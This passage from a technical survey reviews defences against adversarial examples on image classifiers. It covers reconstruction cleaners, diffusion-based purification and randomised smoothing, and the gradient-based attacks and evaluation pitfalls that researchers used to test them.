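The classifier loss adds up the losses for all the copied reformers and falls as the classifier moves towards a chosen wrong label. The detector loss adds up how far the image exceeds each copied detector's threshold. The search adjusts the weights c and d for each image. Carlini and Wagner made their detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed them would probably pass the real ones too.

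The same paper describes a simple attack that computes gradients through APE-GAN's generator and the classifier together. The table gives results for the first 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The distances are mean ℓ2 distances between the original and attacked images.

| Defence | Dataset | Attack success | Distance without defence | Distance with defence |
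| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Both defences force the attacker to make somewhat larger changes, but the change of 0.45 needed to defeat MagNet on CIFAR-10 is still below the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. MagNet's random choice among autoencoders did not help either. Meng and Chen had tested it only against attacks prepared for a single autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner designed their images to fool 32 autoencoders at once, and these images nearly always fooled autoencoders they had never seen.

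Cleaning with APE-GAN moved the attacked images further from the originals, raising their mean distance from 4.3 to 5.8. The paper does not explain why both figures are larger than its other distances. The attack produced changes that the generator amplified, and faint lines in the attacked digits became more visible in the rebuilt ones.

The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues did even worse. It is a differentiable network with no randomness, so Athalye and Carlini could run PGD through it without modification in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). With a perturbation limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label every time. Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% accuracy at the same limit, but against attacks computed on the classifier alone.

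Athalye and Carlini also tested Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% as well. For 97% of images, the attack made the system give a chosen wrong label in at least nine of ten runs.

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable an image is, to search near the input for a more probable image. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. They dismissed attacks through the whole system because the calculation is so long that its gradients vanish, and because such attacks would need too much computation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with BPDA, treating the reconstruction step as the identity function when they computed gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

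Defense-GAN was the most resistant of these defences. Instead of working backwards through its long search for the closest picture its generator can produce, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner searched over the generator's input z for a picture G(z) that was close to the original digit but that the classifier got wrong:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · (classifier loss at G(z))

An attacker can search the pictures that Defense-GAN's generator can produce for one that the classifier gets wrong. This attack always succeeded, and it had to change the original image only about 1.5 times as much as an attack on the undefended classifier. Even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such a picture unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. This is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie off the surface of natural images, at least if the generator's output represents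 that surface.

But these pictures did not fool the actual defence, because its search is imperfect and returns a slightly different picture, which the classifier often gets right. The BPDA attack did better, but the classifier still labelled 55% of pictures correctly, even with changes up to 2.7 times the average size needed without a defence. Defense-GAN therefore kept some robustness because its search worked less well than intended. The test used only MNIST.

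Another response was to make gradients even harder to obtain. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, designed cleaning steps to defeat BPDA and EOT. The steps have to be random and non-differentiable, and they have to change the image enough that the identity function is a poor substitute for them. They combine a form of compression with either random rescaling or random dropping and shifting of pixels. Even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT, the attacks produced the chosen wrong label less than 7% of the time.

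This result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The defence is designed to mask gradients, so a failed gradient attack is little evidence of how many adversarial examples remain. The attacker also had to produce a particular wrong label, which is easier to defend against than an attack that can produce any wrong label. The identity function is also not the only possible substitute for the reconstruction network when computing gradients. An evaluator could instead train a second network to imitate it and use that network's gradients.

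### Learned compression and realism

Räber and colleagues used such an imitation network to test image compressors, and their results are the strongest evidence that some reconstruction defences work against an informed attacker. A learned compressor is an encoder-decoder network that stores an image in few bits. Its training loss balances three aims:

L = (bits used) + λ · (distortion) − β · (realism)

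Distortion is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. Realism is how closely rebuilt images, as a group, match the statistics of natural ones. A compressor optimised only for low distortion may blur the leaves of a tree, while a realistic one produces plausible leaves that differ from the real ones.

Räber and colleagues propose that realism helps by keeping the rebuilt image close to what the classifier learned from and by covering up the attacker's changes with invented detail. To test this, they put several compressors in front of ImageNet classifiers. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable realism setting, HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of the Hyperprior compressor, and JPEG and ELIC have no realistic version.

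They ran PGD with true gradients through the compressor and four adaptive attacks:

- BPDA with the identity function in place of the compressor.
- BPDA with a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor.
- An attack on the compressor alone, which tries to make the rebuilt image as different as possible from the input.
- An attack that uses gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting.

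The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under the strongest attack tested on each compressor. MRIC was tested only against attacks that use true gradients, either at its own realism setting or at a different one.

| Compressor | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism | 16/255, low realism | 16/255, high realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
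| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| JPEG | 5.2% | – | 0.2% | – | 0.0% | – |
| ELIC | 16.4% | – | 5.0% | – | 0.3% | – |

The more realistic version did better in every comparison, partly because it was more accurate on unmodified images. With CRDR, the ResNet-50 correctly classified 61.7% of these images at high realism but only 46.0% at low realism. Realism seems to help beyond that, since the attack at 4/255 left the realistic version with 56% of its standard accuracy and the other with only 35%. Both versions greatly reduce the classifier's standard accuracy, which was 80.6% without compression.

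Räber and colleagues checked for gradient masking in several ways. Hyperprior was an obvious case. PGD at 4/255 using its true gradients left accuracy at 78.8%, about the same as without an attack, and replacing those gradients with random noise made no real difference. When the attack used the U-Net's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

For high-realism CRDR, by contrast, attacks using true gradients reduced accuracy to 35.9% at 4/255, compared with 47.6% using the U-Net's gradients and 56.4% using the identity function. Gradients from another realism setting gave a slightly stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 34.5%. If gradient masking explained the robustness, the substitutes should have given stronger attacks than the true gradients. Accuracy also fell close to zero at large budgets with enough steps, as it should when gradients are useful.

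They also measured how unevenly the loss changes around an attacked image, because a jagged loss surface makes gradients misleading. The standard deviation was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. Higher realism therefore did not increase masking, but CRDR probably causes some at either setting. Another sign of masking is that, at 16/255, attacks using the U-Net's gradients worked better against high-realism CRDR than attacks using the true gradients, leaving 8.0% accuracy instead of 13.9%.

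The bigger weakness is that most of the tests used only ten PGD steps. For CRDR, Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
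| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The realistic version is still more robust, but at 4/255 it loses nearly half of its apparent robustness. The ten-step figures for the other compressors are probably also too high. Räber and colleagues compare CRDR's 35.9% after ten steps with 33.2% and 28.0% for two older adversarially trained models. This comparison overstates CRDR's relative robustness, because its accuracy after 400 steps is well below both figures, and an adversarially trained network usually loses much less accuracy when PGD takes more steps.

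The experiments also did not use multiple random seeds and left out diffusion-based compressors, which are the most realistic but take a lot of computation to attack. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, realistic compressors still did better than less realistic ones, but robustness was lower overall. At 4/255, the transformer's accuracy with CRDR was 27.3% at high realism and 14.4% at low realism.

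Realism therefore seems to give some real robustness, but much less than the best adversarial training, which reaches 62% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under a stronger attack.

### Is it reasonable to keep the cleaner secret?

If an informed attacker can defeat most cleaning networks, a defender might try to keep the network secret. Meng and Chen compared MagNet's randomly chosen autoencoder to the key of a cipher. But a cipher key works only on messages encrypted with it, whereas the attack that Carlini and Wagner developed using their own autoencoders also defeated the defender's.

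Some secrecy is still reasonable. In their white-box tests, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner let the attacker know how a defence draws its random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw for a given image. For tests in which the defender hides the weights, they would give the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to submit images. Athalye and Carlini add that any serious attacker would consider the possibility that a defence is in place.

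An experiment in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an attacker may not need to know which cleaner the defender uses. The researchers computed attacks at 4/255 through one fast diffusion-based cleaner and a ResNet-50. They then tested the attacked images on eight other cleaners in front of the same classifier: two filters, JPEG and five diffusion-based defences. They did not query these eight systems or use their gradients.

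The attacks caused errors on 58% to 96% of images, depending on the cleaner, averaging about 80%. Ordinary PGD on the classifier alone caused errors on about 16%, and about 7% of images were misclassified after cleaning even without an attack. Attacks computed through a simple averaging filter as the stand-in caused errors on only 7% to 13% of images with four of the five diffusion-based defences. An attacker therefore needs a stand-in that removes attacks about as well as the hidden cleaner does.

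The main limitation of this experiment is that the attacker knew the exact classifier. A defender who trained their own classifier and also kept it secret would be harder to attack, but many systems use publicly available classifiers.

A defence can still work much better while attackers don't know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple cleaning methods on images of 60 online shop pages meant for AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when they did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. With only 60 pages, each figure is uncertain by several points or more, but most of the accuracy was clearly lost when the attacker knew about the defence.

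## Do diffusion models clean images better than autoencoders?

An autoencoder rebuilds an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model removes a little random noise at each of many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to build a cleaning step called DiffPure, and reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Stronger attacks have since reduced that to about 42%, which is still much higher than the single-pass networks achieved. On ImageNet at 4/255, an attack with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22% or 34%, depending on the classifier, compared with 0% for the guided denoiser.

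### Adding noise and taking it away

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise ε of varying strength to natural images, and a network ε_θ learns to predict that noise from the noisy image x_t:

L = E ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

DiffPure takes a diffusion model that has already learned this from unmodified images and places it in front of an ordinary classifier. Neither needs any retraining. The defence then works as follows:

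1. Choose a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Mix the incoming image x_a with Gaussian noise: x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
3. Remove the noise step by step until time 0.
4. Classify the result.

In its simplest form, each step of the removal is

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z

Here β_t sets the amount of noise in step t, α_t is the value of α at that step, and z is fresh random noise. The step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the image and adds a little new noise. (Nie and colleagues use a continuous version, which a computer solves as a stochastic differential equation.)

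For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1. That is about 41 of the 255 brightness steps, or five times the most the attacker can change any pixel.

Even so, adding the noise doesn't cancel the attack's effect on the classifier. In the earlier linear example, the attack shifts the classifier's score by 0.96, while random noise of this size typically shifts it by about 0.09. The attack disappears only if the denoiser removes it along with the noise.

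### How much noise?

Nie and colleagues proved that as noise increases, attacked images and ordinary images become harder to tell apart as groups. But this does not guarantee that an individual image still shows the same kind of object after cleaning. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that too much noise can turn it into a natural image of another class.

A second theorem limits how far the cleaned image x̂ can be from the original x. With high probability,

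‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(e^{2γ} − 1) + C₂ · γ

where δ is the attacker's change, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*. More noise therefore allows a larger error. The bound never falls below the size of the attack itself, so it describes what the noise costs but not what it gains.

In practice, robust accuracy is highest at an intermediate amount of noise. When Lee and Kim (2023) varied the noise on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, robust accuracy rose until about t* = 0.2 and then fell, while standard accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased.

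Nie and colleagues also compared DiffPure with an autoencoder on detecting eyeglasses in face photographs. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 0% with a variational autoencoder, 75.0% with the best GAN-based cleaner and 90.6% with DiffPure. But they attacked every method using BPDA with the identity function, which approximates an autoencoder that nearly copies its input much better than it approximates a diffusion model, so the comparison probably exaggerates DiffPure's lead.

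### Why the first figure was too high

To compute DiffPure's exact gradient through every denoising step, ordinary software would have to keep all the intermediate calculations in memory, which is usually impossible. Most of the fall in DiffPure's robust accuracy came from better ways to work around this memory limit. The figures below are all for WRN-28-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each measured on roughly 500 images.

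| Year | Attack and gradient | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| 2023 | PGD, gradients through a shortened cleaning process | 46.84% |
| 2023 | DiffAttack, with an extra loss during denoising | 46.88% |
| 2026 | Adaptive-step PGD, exact gradients | 42.75% |

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient wrong.

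Lee and Kim computed gradients through a surrogate that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary software could handle it. The defence they attacked still used all its steps. Switching PGD from adjoint to surrogate gradients reduced accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD even with surrogate gradients, leaving accuracy at 63.60%, and BPDA left it at 81.45%.

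Weak attacks can also mislead designers. GDMP, another diffusion defence, steers the denoising so that the result stays close to the input. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of closeness, mean squared error (MSE) and structural similarity (SSIM):

| Steering | Standard accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| MSE | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
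| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The steering seems to improve standard accuracy, but it removes most of the robustness against the stronger attack, presumably because staying close to the input also preserves the adversarial perturbation. This loss doesn't appear under BPDA.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) tries to cause a wrong label and also pushes the partly denoised images away from the images that had the same noise level while noise was being added. This second goal gives the attack a useful signal partway through the process, where gradients from the classifier may have become weak. The attack reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 40.93% to 28.13% with perturbations of up to 4/255.

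In the later paper *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report that the extra goal disrupts the search for a wrong label, which suggests that it hurts more than it helps. They also found errors in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients. In some, rounding caused the backward pass to evaluate the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward pass. Others averaged over too few random draws or ignored the gradient of the steering.

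Kassis and colleagues also counted successful attacks differently. In their worst-case test, an attack succeeds if any one of several random cleanings leads to an error, as it might if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. With corrected gradients, robust accuracy under this test fell below 17.19%. That figure is not comparable with those in the table, because repeated cleanings give an attack more chances to succeed. If each cleaning has a 10% chance of failing, at least one of ten will fail about 65% of the time.

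A defender can instead clean the image several times and take the most common label. In a talk on the same work, Kassis gives a robust accuracy of at most 39.45% for this majority vote. Kassis and colleagues then defeated the vote too, using smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not dilute as easily. *TARO* (2026) likewise measured 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure under this attack. However, the attack limits how much the image changes on a perceptual measure, so it may exceed the usual budget of 8/255.

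### The test with exact gradients

The most careful test of DiffPure at the usual budgets comes from Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They used gradient checkpointing, which saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step and discards the calculations in between. On the way back, the program recomputes one step at a time and applies the chain rule:

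∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t

It can then discard that step's calculations before moving to the next. Memory use stays constant however many steps there are, but the computation takes about twice as long. Du and colleagues checked the results against ordinary gradients where memory allowed and found almost no difference.

They also separated the attack from the scoring. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 100 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random cleanings. They then saved the attacked image, cleaned it 50 more times and classified it by averaging the classifier's outputs.

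Averaging over many cleanings makes the results more repeatable. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy with a single cleaning was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 cleanings, it ranged only from 55.0% to 58.3%. Averaging also prevents an attack from counting as successful because of one unlucky cleaning. When Du and colleagues used averaging to rescore images made with DiffAttack, accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported.

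The main results come from 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 50 cleanings each:

| Cleaner | PGD, adaptive steps | PGD, fixed steps | BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 42.75% | 41.76% | 86.08% |
| Discrete-step diffusion | 35.29% | 35.48% | 76.47% |
| Energy-based model | 6.08% | 6.08% | 49.80% |

DiffPure loses more than half its accuracy when the attacker uses the right gradient, but BPDA lowers it only from 93.33% to 86.08%, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues, who studied how attacks transfer between cleaners, attribute this to BPDA's use of the identity function to approximate the cleaner. The approximation works well for filters and JPEG because they leave an ordinary image almost unchanged. It fails for a diffusion model, which makes substantial, structured changes even to an unattacked image.

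Du and colleagues also tested the older attacks on CIFAR-10 with their own scoring. Accuracy was 50.59% under the surrogate-gradient attack on the same 510 images. It was 91.67% under the adjoint-gradient attack on a much smaller sample, which means that attack had almost no effect. Each exact-gradient result could be off by about 4 points because of the sample size.

A later test on ImageNet used only 100 images and 50 attack steps, with perturbations of up to 4/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a wider network, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% that Nie and colleagues reported. Each of the new figures could be off by 8 or 9 points, but the drop for the ResNet-50 is too large for the choice of images alone to explain.

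The energy-based model in the table works differently from a diffusion model. Its network U gives each image a single number, its energy, which should be low for natural images. Cleaning takes 1,500 small steps towards lower energy, with some random noise z at each:

x_{k+1} = x_k − (η²/2) · ∇U(x_k) + η · z

where η sets the step size. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 54.90% under BPDA, and exact gradients reduced this to 6.08%. However, Du and colleagues attacked a retrained version. Each cleaning step already uses a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which is zero or undefined for the original network's piecewise-linear components. They replaced those components with smooth ones. BPDA gave similar results on both versions (49.80% and 53.5%), so the original is probably about as weak.

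Finally, they cleaned CIFAR-10 images with discrete-step diffusion models trained on other datasets. With a model trained on food pictures, standard accuracy was 82.75% but robust accuracy was only 7.65%. With one trained on CINIC-10, standard accuracy was 90.43% and robust accuracy was 37.89%, slightly higher than with the model trained on CIFAR-10. But CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with pictures from ImageNet, so the second test is weak evidence of how well a model cleans kinds of images it has never seen.

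### Cleaning or randomness?

Nie and colleagues argued that DiffPure is robust because noise washes out the attack and the denoiser returns the image to the set of natural ones. One of their experiments suggested another cause, the randomness of the denoising steps. When they removed the fresh noise from those steps and kept only the initial noise, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the random numbers the defence would draw. They compared two versions of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, one that adds fresh noise at every denoising step and one that adds only the initial noise.

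When the attacker knew the initial noise, the second version lost almost all its robustness. The first kept much of its robustness in that case, but lost most of it when the attacker knew every draw. If the initial noise were removing the attack, an attacker who knew its value should have weakened both versions about equally. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence relies mainly on randomness to hide the best direction of attack, and that it removes attacks only weakly.

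This is good evidence that each cleaning is easy to fool, but an ordinary white-box attacker doesn't know the random draws in advance. The experiment also does not show that randomness would protect a classifier without a good denoiser. The model trained on food pictures also cleans at random, yet its robust accuracy was 7.65%, so what the denoiser has learned must matter too.

The size of the effect also depends on the attack. When Liu and colleagues used PGD and averaged each gradient over ten draws, the two versions were much closer, at 47.27% with fresh noise and 42.19% without. So much of the 31-point gap Nie and colleagues measured probably came from adjoint gradients that worked badly against the more random version.

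Kassis and colleagues give a different argument against the idea that denoising makes an attacked image natural again. The denoiser is a neural network with adversarial examples of its own, so an attacker can make it produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes the attacker as adjusting the denoiser's parameters, but the weights stay fixed and only the image's path through the denoiser changes. The success of their attacks is better evidence for their argument than the theorem is.

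Wang and colleagues reach a similar view by mapping how cleaners respond to small changes to an image. Cleaning rarely undid those changes and more often smoothed them into a consistent direction. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports better robustness after removing DiffPure's initial noise, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the noise washes out adversarial changes.

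If removal is the weak part, training should be able to improve it. Liu and colleagues generated attacks on the classifier, reshaped them to resemble Gaussian noise, and added them to the diffusion model's training. They report consistent gains in robustness across several diffusion methods and datasets.

### Newer designs

*ADBM* (2024) also retrains the diffusion model, so that its reverse process turns a noisy attacked image back into the unattacked original. It criticises earlier tests of DiffPure for using incomplete gradients, or too few attack steps and too few random draws.

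Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, start from models that hide some patches of an image and rebuild them from the rest. Such models rebuild attacked images badly, because the attack makes them draw on irrelevant patches. To clean an image, AMRM-Pure repeatedly changes its pixels to reduce the rebuilding error:

x_s = Clip( x_{s−1} − λ · sign(∇L_rec(x_{s−1})) )

Here L_rec is the reconstruction error, λ is the step size, and Clip limits the total change. This method uses PGD to repair an image instead of attacking it.

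Dou and colleagues built one version on a masked autoencoder and another on MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also rebuilds hidden patches. They also tuned each version with a classification loss. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of model. The table shows results on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, under a 200-step PGD attack with 20 random draws per gradient.

| Cleaner | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
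| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% |
| ADBM | 91.90% | 47.70% |
| AMRM-Pure, autoencoder | 88.57% | 40.53% |
| AMRM-Pure, autoencoder, tuned | 90.09% | 45.15% |
| AMRM-Pure, diffusion | 92.03% | 50.57% |
| AMRM-Pure, diffusion, tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% |

The diffusion version beats the autoencoder by 10 points without tuning and by 17 with it. (DiffPure and ADBM had the advantage of a larger classifier.)

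The 62.13% result needs an independent test. The sign function in the cleaning step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so even an exact gradient doesn't show how the cleaning responds to an attack. Unless the attacker replaces the sign function with a smooth one, the attack is close to BPDA with the identity function, which left accuracy at 86% with DiffPure.

Nguyen and colleagues designed NADD to add much more noise than DiffPure without causing the damage this normally would. During denoising, it repeatedly corrects the image to keep it within a ring around the input. The outer edge keeps the content recognisable, and the inner edge stops the image from returning too close to the attacked one.

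NADD's robust accuracy on ImageNet is 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255. NADD needs only 29 denoising steps, few enough to compute full gradients. In Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure, accuracy was 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so NADD's true robust accuracy could be well below 44%. The best adversarially trained ImageNet model reaches 62% under the same attack and budget, so NADD's result does not beat all adversarial training methods, as Nguyen and colleagues claim it does.

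### Running cost and adversarial training

An adversarially trained classifier is no slower to use than an ordinary one of the same size. A diffusion defence runs a large network many times for each image. Nguyen and colleagues measured these times per ImageNet image on an H100, a fast data-centre chip:

| Cleaner | Denoising steps | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
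| Lee and Kim's defence | 620 in total, over 8 rounds | 46.98 |

DiffPure would take more than three minutes per image to average over 50 cleanings, as Du and colleagues did, if it ran the cleanings one after another. AMRM-Pure is not much faster. Dou and colleagues measured 62.5 seconds for their tuned diffusion version and 81.5 seconds for DiffPure, with batches of 32 ImageNet images on an older chip.

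These defences are also slow to test, so most results are based on about 500 images. An exact-gradient attack on DiffPure took Du and colleagues about 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 4 minutes for the surrogate.

Lee and Kim offer the fairest comparison between diffusion defences and adversarial training, because they attacked both with PGD and used the same type of classifier. Their own diffusion defence cleans each image in eight rounds with gradually increasing noise and combines ten of these runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had a robust accuracy of 55.82%, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure and 66.01% for a network that Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained on generated images. Both diffusion defences had a standard accuracy of about 90%, slightly higher than the adversarially trained network's 87.5%.

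On ImageNet at 4/255, the methods looked about equal. Under PGD with 20 steps, a ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 39.11% with adversarial training, 38.71% with DiffPure and 42.15% with Lee and Kim's defence. But these attacks on the diffusion defences used surrogate gradients. Du and colleagues later used exact gradients to reduce DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22% with the same type of classifier. Nobody in these studies has repeated that test on Lee and Kim's defence.

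## Can a cleaning step come with a guarantee?

The robust accuracies of the cleaning networks so far were all measured using attacks, and stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered them. A certified defence instead proves, for a particular image, that no change up to a certain size, called the image's certified radius, can alter the label. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the defence labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

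### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to get such a proof for a large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and build from it a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = argmax over c of P( f(x + n) = c ), where n ~ N(0, σ²I)

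Here n is Gaussian noise and σ is its standard deviation, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Suppose f gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.58. For p = 0.80 it is 0.84, and the same noise gives a radius of about 0.21.

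Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.99. If 99 of only 100 copies were classified as "cat", the bound would be about 0.91, and the radius would shrink from 0.58 to 0.34. The system abstains if the bound is not above one half.

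### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. When an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. If that shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes cannot change.

To find the guaranteed radius, Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most votes. Suppose f labels 99% of the original cloud "cat". In the worst case, the other 1% lies entirely on the side the cloud is moving towards, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The noise in that one direction has a standard deviation of σ, so the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99) from the original image. As the cloud moves, the share of cat votes falls to

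Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ )

With σ = 0.25, a change of size 0.3 reduces the share of cat votes from 99% to 87%. A change of size 0.58 moves the centre of the cloud to the boundary, and the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many cat votes.

The proof uses no information about f except p, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker can compute gradients through f. It also shows that R is the largest radius anyone can prove from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond R.

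### Putting a denoiser in front

The theorem applies to an ordinary classifier, but the radius is usually zero because noisy copies look unlike its training images and its votes are spread across classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothed classifiers trained without noise had a certified accuracy at radius 0.5 of 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet. To avoid this problem, Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and a standard accuracy of 67% on ImageNet.

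*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser D in front of an unchanged classifier f. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the image, and the classifier's label for that copy counts as one vote. The theorem applies to the two networks as a single function, f(D(x + n)), so the certificate holds even if the denoiser has adversarial examples of its own.

The cleaning network has an easier task here than in the earlier reconstruction defences, because it has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution. The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues had to remove whatever the attacker added. Part of the attack may well remain after denoising, but the theorem limits how many votes it can change.

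Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers with two losses:

- The squared pixel error, ‖D(x + n) − x‖².
- A stability loss, which is low when the classifier gives the denoised copy the same label as the original image.

The second loss resembles the one used to train Liao's denoiser. On ImageNet, they trained with pixel error first and then with the stability loss. The denoiser raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. When they had no access to the classifier's internals and trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers, certified accuracy still reached 31%. They also used the method to protect commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's, without access to the services' internals. Training the classifier on noisy images still worked much better.

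### An off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models learn to remove the same kind of noise that smoothing adds. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined two public models without training either: a diffusion model with 552 million weights, and BEiT, an ImageNet classifier with 305 million weights and a standard accuracy of 88.6%.

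For each noisy copy, the method finds the time step t at which the diffusion model is trained to remove that much noise, using σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t, where α_t is the noise schedule from the previous section. It then multiplies the copy by √α_t to match the model's scale, denoises it in a single pass and classifies the result. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The column for radius 0 gives standard accuracy.

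| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

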